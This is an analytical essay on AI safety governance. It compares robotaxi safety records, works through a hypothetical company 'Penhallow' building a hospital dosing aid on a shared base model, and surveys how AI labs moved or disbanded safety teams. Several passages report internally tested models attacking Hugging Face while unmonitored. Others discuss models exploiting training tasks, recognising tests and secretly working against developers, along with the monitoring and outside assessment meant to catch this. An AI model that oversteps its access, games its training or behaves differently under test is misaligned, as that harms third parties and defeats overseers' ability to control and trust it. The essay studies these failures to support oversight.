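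Crashes seem to have risen faster than subscriptions, though some increase would be expected as more people used the software. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. That was up 160% on highways and 186% on other roads from the same period of 2025. Part of the increase may be because subscribers used the system more, particularly in cities, where driving is harder.

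Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. *Article 39* states that cars using FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes differences between makes of car. But people choose when to switch FSD on and take over when it struggles, so the hardest miles may be counted as manual driving. FSD's record also improves when an alert driver prevents a crash.

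### Too few robotaxi miles

Tesla started removing the human safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. In July its head of AI software said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles without them, with no "notable" incidents (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He said any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary robotaxis. By September the total had reached a million miles, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026).

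Motorhead found 24 driverless Tesla crashes over nearly two million miles through September, 15 of them in August and September. Another 19 crashes had happened with a monitor aboard. In five of the 43 crashes, an employee was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped or could not continue by itself. A "driverless" Tesla crash may therefore reflect a human's mistake. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a crash during remote driving.

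Tesla's rate of one crash every 83,000 miles isn't directly comparable to Waymo's rate of one injury crash every 1.5 million, because the Tesla figure includes minor bumps. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have one or two injury crashes in two million miles, so one more could double Tesla's injury rate.

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who deals with a difficult situation | The software, sometimes with remote advice | The software, sometimes with a remote driver | The customer behind the wheel |
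| Driverless miles | 271.3 million through June 2026 | Nearly 2 million through September 2026 | None |
| Crashes | About 180 with injuries | 24 of any severity | 236 in July 2026 |
| Main difficulty | Leaves out freeways | Too few miles | Mixes the driver's skill with the software's |

An earlier estimate of Tesla's crash rate depends heavily on which crashes are counted. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported 14 Tesla robotaxi crashes in about 800,000 miles, eight times the rate for an average American driver. IIHS had judged only 22% of automated-vehicle crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. If the same share applied to Tesla, three of the 14 would count, and its rate would be roughly twice the human one. Tesla's share may be higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents in 2025. The transport researcher David Zipper, quoted by Fortune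 (2026) that month, thought nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

Tesla has kept expanding. Its robotaxis drove 558,000 miles without monitors in their best week, which ended on 18 October, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). In September Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and it planned to sell some to the public by the end of the year. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the car's first two months.

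On the day of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had decided that the car met federal standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October it began evaluating a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones, but neither the audit nor the petition is a finding of fault.

### Why the separate units differed

Waymo, Cruise and Uber's self-driving division all worked apart from a consumer business. Waymo has the best-documented safety record in the industry, but Cruise lost its permit, and one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian after the division neglected basic safety management. Separation therefore can't explain Waymo's record by itself. Tesla builds its software inside a consumer business, but its record is too hard to compare with the others to show whether that makes the software more dangerous.

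Money may have helped Waymo, since Alphabet paid for the project for eleven years before it opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. But GM spent billions on Cruise too. Alphabet's patience seems to explain Waymo's progress better than the size of its budget, though the effect of patience is hard to separate from that of company structure. A separate company with a patient owner has no car launch to meet, which is roughly what the theory of separate units predicts. Cruise's fate suggests that the owner's patience matters more than having a separate company.

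Sensors might account for some of the difference between Waymo and Tesla. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, whereas Tesla relies on cameras. Sensors can't account for the differences among the separate units, because Cruise and Uber also used lidar. Uber's software could not handle a pedestrian away from a crossing, and a better sensor would not have fixed that.

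Regulation varies between states. American carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, while most other countries require approval before launch, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). California also requires permits, which it can restrict or withdraw, and Tesla does not have the one it would need to offer paid driverless rides there. But Waymo and Cruise both operated under California's rules. Waymo also opened its public service in Phoenix, near Tempe, in Arizona, whose oversight the NTSB had criticised.

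The investigations provide more evidence about how these companies managed safety than about the effect of their place in a corporate group. Uber relied on one person to monitor an unfinished system and had no manager responsible for preventing accidents. Cruise disbanded its response team soon after the collision, before gathering information from key witnesses. Waymo set criteria for each release and published enough data for IIHS to check its results. Tesla could avoid these failures and adopt Waymo's practices without moving engineers out of its car business.

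## Can a separate unit vouch for a model it did not build?

Waymo, Cruise and Uber each developed the software that drove their cars. Penhallow's hospital and defence teams would have less control, even as separate companies, because they adapt a base model that other people trained. Anthropic and OpenAI also build their government products on their general models. At Penhallow, consumer demand determines when a new base model appears and what it is good at, so the dosing team has to deal with a changed model every few months, regardless of whether hospitals want one.

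### What the hospital team can check

The dosing team knows its task, so it can write test cases and compare the model's doses with a pharmacist's. It designs the screen, so it can require a nurse to confirm that a weight is in kilograms. It can also limit the product's use, for instance by blocking requests about children or chemotherapy.

Testing the task gives the team only limited assurance. Suppose a new version makes no dangerous errors on 3,000 test patients. A standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at three divided by the number of tests, so the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, provided the test patients resemble real ones. Hospitals that request 200,000 doses a year could still get up to 200 dangerous ones. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million test patients without an error, and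 the team would have to repeat the test for the next version of the model.

The team can't inspect the training data by testing the finished model. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what developers could disclose before a large training run, publicly or to trusted partners. These disclosures include a description of the data, any steps to stop people from poisoning it with harmful examples, and the capabilities the developer expects. Penhallow could easily give its own hospital team all of this. But a description of the data might mention old medical textbooks without revealing that the model had learned an obsolete dose from one of them.

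Nobody, including the people who trained the model, has a full list of its learned tendencies. It might defer to a doctor who sounds confident, or be more careful when it recognises a test. The dosing team can look for tendencies it has thought of, but will probably miss others.

The base model may also change without the dosing team's knowledge. The team could ask the model the same 500 questions every morning and compare the answers, which would catch some changes. It would be better for the base model team to number every version and keep the old one running until the dosing team had tested its replacement.

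### Parts built for an unknown car

Carmakers have a similar problem when they buy a part from a supplier who does not know which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". According to Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, the supplier develops the part based on assumptions about what the rest of the vehicle will do and what safety requirements the part will have to meet, and the carmaker later checks whether those assumptions hold in its own vehicle. The supplier also provides a safety manual, which ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* defines as the constraints and required activities for anyone who integrates or uses the part.

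Šljivo and colleagues found that the standard gave little guidance on recording and checking the assumptions, so they proposed writing them as contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the part's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour. A strong contract must hold wherever the part is used, while a weak contract covers behaviour that depends on the setting. They tried the method on software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position, and reused that software in two different machines.

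Penhallow's base model team might offer the dosing team contracts like these:

| | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contract | The hospital software sends every weight in kilograms | The model states a unit with every dose |
| Weak contract | The patient is an adult with healthy kidneys | The dose is within 10% of a pharmacist's |

The "if" column would be useful straight away. It would have exposed the mismatch between pounds and kilograms, and from it the dosing team would know to block requests about children until someone offers a contract that covers them. The column would be harder for the defence team to use, because that team may not be allowed to tell the base model team what the ministry does with the tool.

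The method breaks down in the "then" column. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that the standard calls for a full specification of what a component does, which engineers can't write for software that learns from inevitably incomplete data. That analysis was about machine learning in cars, where the task is at least known in advance, while Penhallow's base model has no fixed list of tasks.

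A guarantee about the model alone would also provide less assurance than a guarantee about a brake controller. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that prompts, connected tools and users' working habits shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from the system around it. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), the guide to the car standard, covers only hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's normal performance, but a model that recommends a dangerous dose may be working just as it was trained to.

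### Walls around the model

Partitioning is the other established answer. A car's computer may run both the music player and part of the braking system. Engineers give each program its own memory and a guaranteed share of the processor, so that a crash in the music player can't overwrite the braking software or delay it. They can then build the music player to an ordinary standard. If they can't show that the two are properly separated, they usually must build both to the standard the brakes require.

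Penhallow can separate nearly everything around its model. The hospitals can have their own copy of the model on their own servers, with separate patient records and a separate release schedule. Heavy chatbot traffic would then never delay a dose, and changes to the chatbot's instructions would never affect the hospitals.

The separate unit can also put an independent check between the model and the patient. ISO's guide gives the example of an airbag that must not go off by accident. Two independent sensors, pointing in different directions, each control a separate firing circuit, and the airbag inflates only if both circuits close. Penhallow could similarly show a dose only when the model's result agrees with that of a conventional calculator that uses a published formula. A second copy of the model would not work as the check because it would make the same mistakes. But hospitals want the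 model mostly for patients whom the formula handles badly, and when the two results disagree for such a patient, someone still has to work out which is wrong.

The model has nothing comparable to separate memory. Training adjusts one large set of numbers that the model uses for recipes, doses and sensor logs alike, so a change made for the chatbot can't be isolated from the dosing aid. Penhallow could train a small add-on for dosing and keep the chatbot's add-ons out of the hospital copy. That would contain some later changes, but both products would still share any fault in the base model.

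If Penhallow applied the car engineers' rule strictly, it would have to build the whole base model to the standard the dosing aid needs. This would be very expensive, and nobody yet knows how to do it. But the rule rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever says a change to the chatbot can't affect the hospitals.

### Safety cases for a component

The hospital team could do much more if the base model came with its own safety case, which the team could build into the safety case for the dosing aid. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from such component safety cases and that developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply them.

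They reached this conclusion by working through an invented case in which a company that makes robots to work alongside people wants to use an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. They examined the danger that the agent was scheming, meaning that it secretly pursued aims of its own, partly because Google DeepMind had already published a safety case on scheming that could serve as a component. They didn't survey real customers, so the exercise can't show how much a component safety case would help in practice. It is easy to see why one would help, though, since a robot maker has no way to investigate how someone else's model came to behave as it does.

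Earlier thinking about AI safety cases left companies like the robot maker to work out what a developer's argument about its model implied for their own software. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) held that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, but its definition of a developer excluded companies that build products on those systems.

Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", which would cover only the first and largest stage of training. They argue that the stages of a model's development affect one another and that a safety case is supposed to consider the whole system. They accept studying components, as conventional safety cases do, but worry about a standalone argument about one component. They also warn of "paper safety", where people produce a document to confirm a decision they have already made.

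A component case would therefore help the dosing team only if it documented which data the trainers removed and why, where the model is known to be weak, and which changes would invalidate the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record such decisions throughout development, and only the base model team could do that at Penhallow. A statement that testers had looked for dangerous behaviour and found none would add little to the dosing team's own tests.

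Someone in the hospital unit would then have to understand the document. Barrett and colleagues worry that safety cases no longer prove that anyone understands the system, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that sound coherent. They propose that whoever approves a system write a personal statement of understanding. The approver would have to show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The approver would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

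At Penhallow, the head of the hospital unit might have to write, "I do not know what the model learned about kidney disease, and I am relying on the calculator to catch its mistakes." A chief executive would probably find that statement more informative than 200 pages of test results. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of an approver's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### Danger before there is a product

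A model can do harm before a hospital or a ministry starts using it, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing internally had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026)). The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It could do harm without the involvement of a product team or government division, and a board like Penhallow's, which approves releases to hospitals, would have had nothing to review.

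OpenAI's rules had focused on model releases. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models and, only "in some cases", internal ones. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

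Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. But the release schedule was evidently putting pressure on safety work well before there was a product, and a boundary between product teams would not have removed that pressure.

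OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, move the demand for evidence to this earlier stage. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can continue. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

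According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation should cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Staff should check whether the model is exploiting faults in its training tasks to get high scores, and whether it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. They should keep records of the model's activity that nobody can alter. If an urgent alert goes unanswered past its deadline, the affected training should pause automatically.

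Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The performance reviews of those in charge of a run also cover its safety, and internal bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents.

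This is stricter than the arrangement Caputo criticised in 2024, when the safety advisers could only recommend precautions. It is still not independent approval, because research leaders help to build the models whose training they would be stopping. The separate vetoes partly make up for this, since one cautious reviewer is enough to stop training. The performance reviews will have little effect if safety counts for as little in them as it did in Boeing's executive bonuses.

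Developers often use one model to write training data for another or to grade its answers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under one of the guidelines, OpenAI wants to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model so that it can undo the effects. Suppose a faulty research model at Penhallow had written thousands of practice conversations for the shared base model. Without a record of this, the dosing team would have no reason to suspect that its product was affected.

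The guidelines describe what OpenAI intends to do, and the company was still putting them into practice when it published them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public can use it. A hospital unit would normally receive a model only after the first two stages, so it would have to trust whoever was in charge of them.

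### What each option would cost

Penhallow could give its hospitals a frozen version of the base model, train a separate model for them, or raise the standard of the base model for everyone.

Freezing the model is probably the cheapest option. Aircraft makers already freeze software after certification, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes, whereas developers keep retraining AI systems and giving them new data and tools. With a frozen model, the dosing team's evidence stays valid and experience on the wards adds to it. The team would also have to freeze the instructions, tools and reference data around the model, since a change to any of these can alter its answers. But medicine changes, and a dosing aid that lacks information about a new drug, or about a new warning on an old one, gradually becomes dangerous in a different way. Penhallow might therefore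 freeze a new version once a year and repeat the tests each time. Freezing also preserves any fault already in the base model.

A separately trained model would give the hospital unit control of its data and schedule, much as Waymo has. The unit could make the model smaller and leave out abilities that no hospital needs. But it would have to pay for the training and hire people who know how to do it. It would also lose the free warnings it gets when millions of chatbot users find faults in a shared model. The specification problem would remain, because a model trained only on medical records still learns from incomplete data. If the model were powerful enough to be dangerous during training, the unit would also need its own containment and monitoring.

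Better assurance for the base model would help every product, and it is the only one of the three that would protect outsiders while Penhallow was still training and testing that model. One part of such assurance is monitoring like OpenAI's new system, which examines a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's published figure, the system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, and that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model.

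If Penhallow spent $200 million a year on computing for this kind of training, similar monitoring would cost about $40 million. A hospital business with sales of $30 million could not pay for that by itself, so chatbot subscribers would have to cover most of it. The monitoring also would not show whether a dose was right. The hospital team would have to run its own tests for that, whatever Penhallow did to the base model.

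| Option | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Running an old model and retesting each replacement | Faults already in the model, and medical knowledge that goes out of date |
| Separately trained model | Training, specialist staff and fewer users to find faults | Behaviour that nobody can fully specify |
| Assurance for the base model | About 20% more computing for monitoring alone, and slower releases | Whether the model is right for a particular task |

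Penhallow could reasonably combine a frozen version for hospitals with monitoring of the base model for everyone. It would train a separate model only for a task narrow enough for a small one. If it also moved the dosing team into a subsidiary, the two sides would need a contract specifying how long the parent must keep each frozen version running and which training records the subsidiary could read. The chatbot team would want to retire old versions quickly, because the computers that run them could be serving new subscribers.

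## What happened when AI developers moved their safety teams

If Penhallow moved its dosing team into a subsidiary, the subsidiary would last only as long as Penhallow wanted it. British hospitals saw this happen with DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind's health unit had its own outside reviewers. Less than three years after the unit opened, DeepMind announced that Google would absorb it, and the outside reviews ended.

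### DeepMind's hospital unit

DeepMind Health opened in February 2016. Its main product, Streams, was a phone app that warned doctors when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. The app applied a standard National Health Service formula and contained no AI, so it was far easier to check than Penhallow's dosing aid would be.

Many people disliked the idea of a Google company handling patients' records. DeepMind responded by appointing an Independent Review Panel of unpaid outsiders. The panel could question staff, commission its own investigations with a budget from DeepMind, and publish a yearly report, but it could not stop a release or block a contract.

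In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records to test its Streams app. In its 2018 report, the panel reviewing DeepMind's health unit asked what would prevent DeepMind's owner from ordering the unit to break its promises, or a new boss from dropping them. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. DeepMind said the panel, which had suited a British unit, was unlikely to suit a global one.

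Critics pointed out that DeepMind had promised never to connect patients' data to Google's accounts or services. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records and that nothing would move without their consent. Most of the hospital trusts signed new contracts with Google in 2019, and Google withdrew Streams two years later. The critics did not show that Google had ever linked the records to anyone's account. But the hospitals lost the review panel because the company it reviewed had the power to abolish it.

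DeepMind's founders also spent years seeking more legal independence for the whole lab. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. According to the Journal, a board of mostly Google executives would oversee the ethics of the lab's work.

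DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. The lab lost about £477 million in 2019, and the Google group wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which now builds the Gemini models behind Google's chatbot. Nobody knows whether an independent DeepMind would have been more careful, but it would still have needed a rich backer, as Safe Superintelligence does.

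### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and spread its members across its research groups, saying this would integrate the work more deeply. Fortune, citing about half a dozen sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

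Later that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety, as The Decoder reported. The original pledge was for one team, but OpenAI could meet this one with safety work anywhere in the company. The two percentages were also based on different totals.

Suppose Penhallow, an AI developer, owns 10,000 chips and promises its safety team a fifth of them, or 2,000. Three years later it owns 100,000. If the promise covered only the original chips, the team now has 2% of the total. If it also covered chips bought later, the team should have 20,000, but Penhallow could reach that number by counting the chips used to train its chatbot to refuse rude requests, which the chatbot team would have done anyway.

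OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked what IEEE calls financial independence, because it had to ask the company for computing power that product teams also wanted. This is the clearest case of crowding out at an AI developer, but the evidence comes from Leike and unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published accounts that would confirm or refute it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. According to The Decoder, Altman said the company removed clauses that month that had required employees to remain silent and let it revoke stock options already granted. Some people who left before then may have had complaints they never made public.

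### The advisers

Two smaller teams at OpenAI gave advice and did little testing. One of them, AGI Readiness, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that could do most human work. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 because he wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased, both in fact and in appearance, which he thought would be easier from outside. He said when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams.

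OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to help staff and the public understand the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Its six or seven members moved to other teams, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation.

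Closing the two teams left fewer people whose whole job was to question the company's direction. It did not remove the kind of safeguard Penhallow's medical board would provide, because neither team could stop a release.

### Safety under research

OpenAI made a much larger change in July 2026, when it put its safety and research teams under one leader. Stan (2026), citing Wired, reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced the change in a memo. Safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

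The merger gives safety staff a better chance of hearing about a training run before it starts, which is the main attraction of embedded assurance. A safety engineer who objects to the run now takes the objection to someone who is also responsible for research. If Glaese gives safety a lot of weight, the engineer may get a quicker and better decision than a separate department could have got. But the structure leaves much more to one person's judgement.

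Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, still exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and added OpenAI's denial the next day. A spokesperson said the team had not been disbanded and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

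Both sides accept that senior people in existing teams now handle the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether this still counts as a team. According to Constantin, the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

Constantin's main worry was that no single team would assess a model's risks together. Two specialists could each pass a model that was only moderately good at biology and at hacking, without considering that someone might use both abilities to break into a laboratory. Jain can combine the findings, so how serious this problem is depends on how much time and staff Jain has for that, which OpenAI has not made public.

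Critics noticed that OpenAI broke up its dedicated Preparedness team weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The attack came first, so the break-up cannot have caused it. OpenAI still had the team at the time, and that was not enough to prevent the attack.

### Google's move towards lobbying

Google has moved responsibility staff both into and out of DeepMind. In April 2024, it transferred its research division's responsible-AI teams to the lab to bring them closer to the people building the models. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced changes to DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), and TIME's *Inside Google DeepMind's Reshuffle After CEO Demis Hassabis Steps Aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, had left its top job. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported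 that Google was moving about 90 responsibility staff out of the lab in early September.

The staff moved to global affairs, which is closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work. They gain some of what IEEE calls managerial independence, because they no longer answer to the people who build Gemini. But they now share a department with people whose job is to persuade governments, and who have their own reasons to prefer good news. If Penhallow did the same, its safety staff might find that the dosing aid often failed patients with kidney disease while a lobbyist in their department was telling legislators that hospitals didn't need new rules on dosing software.

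Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks and security threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES. I think a team moved away from the engineers is more likely to miss risks than a team that stays with them is to lose its independence, because distance usually means hearing about changes late. That this team will miss more risks is still only a prediction, and it could keep much of its usefulness if DeepMind still had to show it new models early.

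### Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped designers turn the company's principles into product features. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people at its largest and that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. It also reported that a vice-president told staff at the time that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams.

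In 2014, Microsoft broke up a central security group and moved most of it closer to the engineers. In 2023, it kept the central office and cut specialists who worked with product teams. The decisions suggest opposite views of where safety staff belong, but both times the company was trying to release products faster.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products and that they would still support responsible AI work across the company. This is the usual argument for embedding safety staff in product teams. Outsiders cannot tell whether the move worked because they have no measure of how Meta treated the team's advice before and after it.

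Anthropic has had no comparable well-documented break-up of a safety team. Its company-wide safety policy gives duties to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and in October 2024 the company gave that job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan presumably understood the models better than almost any outsider could. But he was helping decide whether the models were safe enough while also leading work to build them and owning a large stake in the company.

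### Three dismissals

A safety team can keep its name, budget and place in the organisation and still lose the people who speak up. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three published a letter denying misconduct. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the letter's addressees as the board's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory bodies.

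OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said it had not fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

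Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might share a document because an investigator needs it and still break a rule about who may see it. Outsiders can't judge the case because there is no public record of what the three shared, what the policy allowed, or whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches by product staff the same way.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise issues, and staff can report problems anonymously. The company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, so the policy does not give safety researchers the outside protection that a proxy holder has at a foreign-owned defence contractor. Caputo's proposed rule against removal without good cause would have protected OpenAI's senior safety advisers, but not necessarily its safety researchers.

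The three researchers also worried that the company's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, and they knew those colleagues well. But outsiders cannot easily measure fear, and the researchers were not neutral witnesses because they were in a dispute with the company.

### Outside assessors with desks inside

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to give more outsiders access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, makes the case for this. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Testers of a finished model also learn little about whether the company's monitoring works, and the model may behave differently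 because it recognises the test. Apollo argues that final testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wanted this kind of access itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI published what it wanted outside assessors to test and the principles it wanted them to follow. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that a criminal could use, but less obviously right for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

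OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal between them.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
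| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI otherwise uses only internally, and to the models' unedited written reasoning. Transluce can also read a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, many records of past runs, and safety case documents. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. It says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

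OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For example, an engineer who is not on the list and wants to tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week would know that OpenAI would hear about it, and would also remember that Korbak blamed his dismissal on his communications with METR.

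Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that an approved engineer could speak freely to Apollo, but Apollo could not publish what the engineer said without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof of its own. If OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. OpenAI could also ask Apollo to remove evidence because it was confidential, but not simply because a finding was unfavourable.

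In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to describe its own limits as essential and calls it "meta-transparency". This right should stop OpenAI from presenting a narrow review as general approval, although readers will still sometimes learn only that something is missing.

### Disputes, money and new jobs

Transluce can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This partly answers Caputo's objection that the directors depend for their information on people chosen by the chief executive, because the committee, which can halt a release, will hear from people OpenAI does not employ.

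Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its auditor. Another conflict remains, because OpenAI approves the individual assessors and will help set the terms of a deeper review planned for early 2027. An assessor that embarrassed the company might worry about getting access for that review, just as an accounting firm worries about being rehired for next year's audit.

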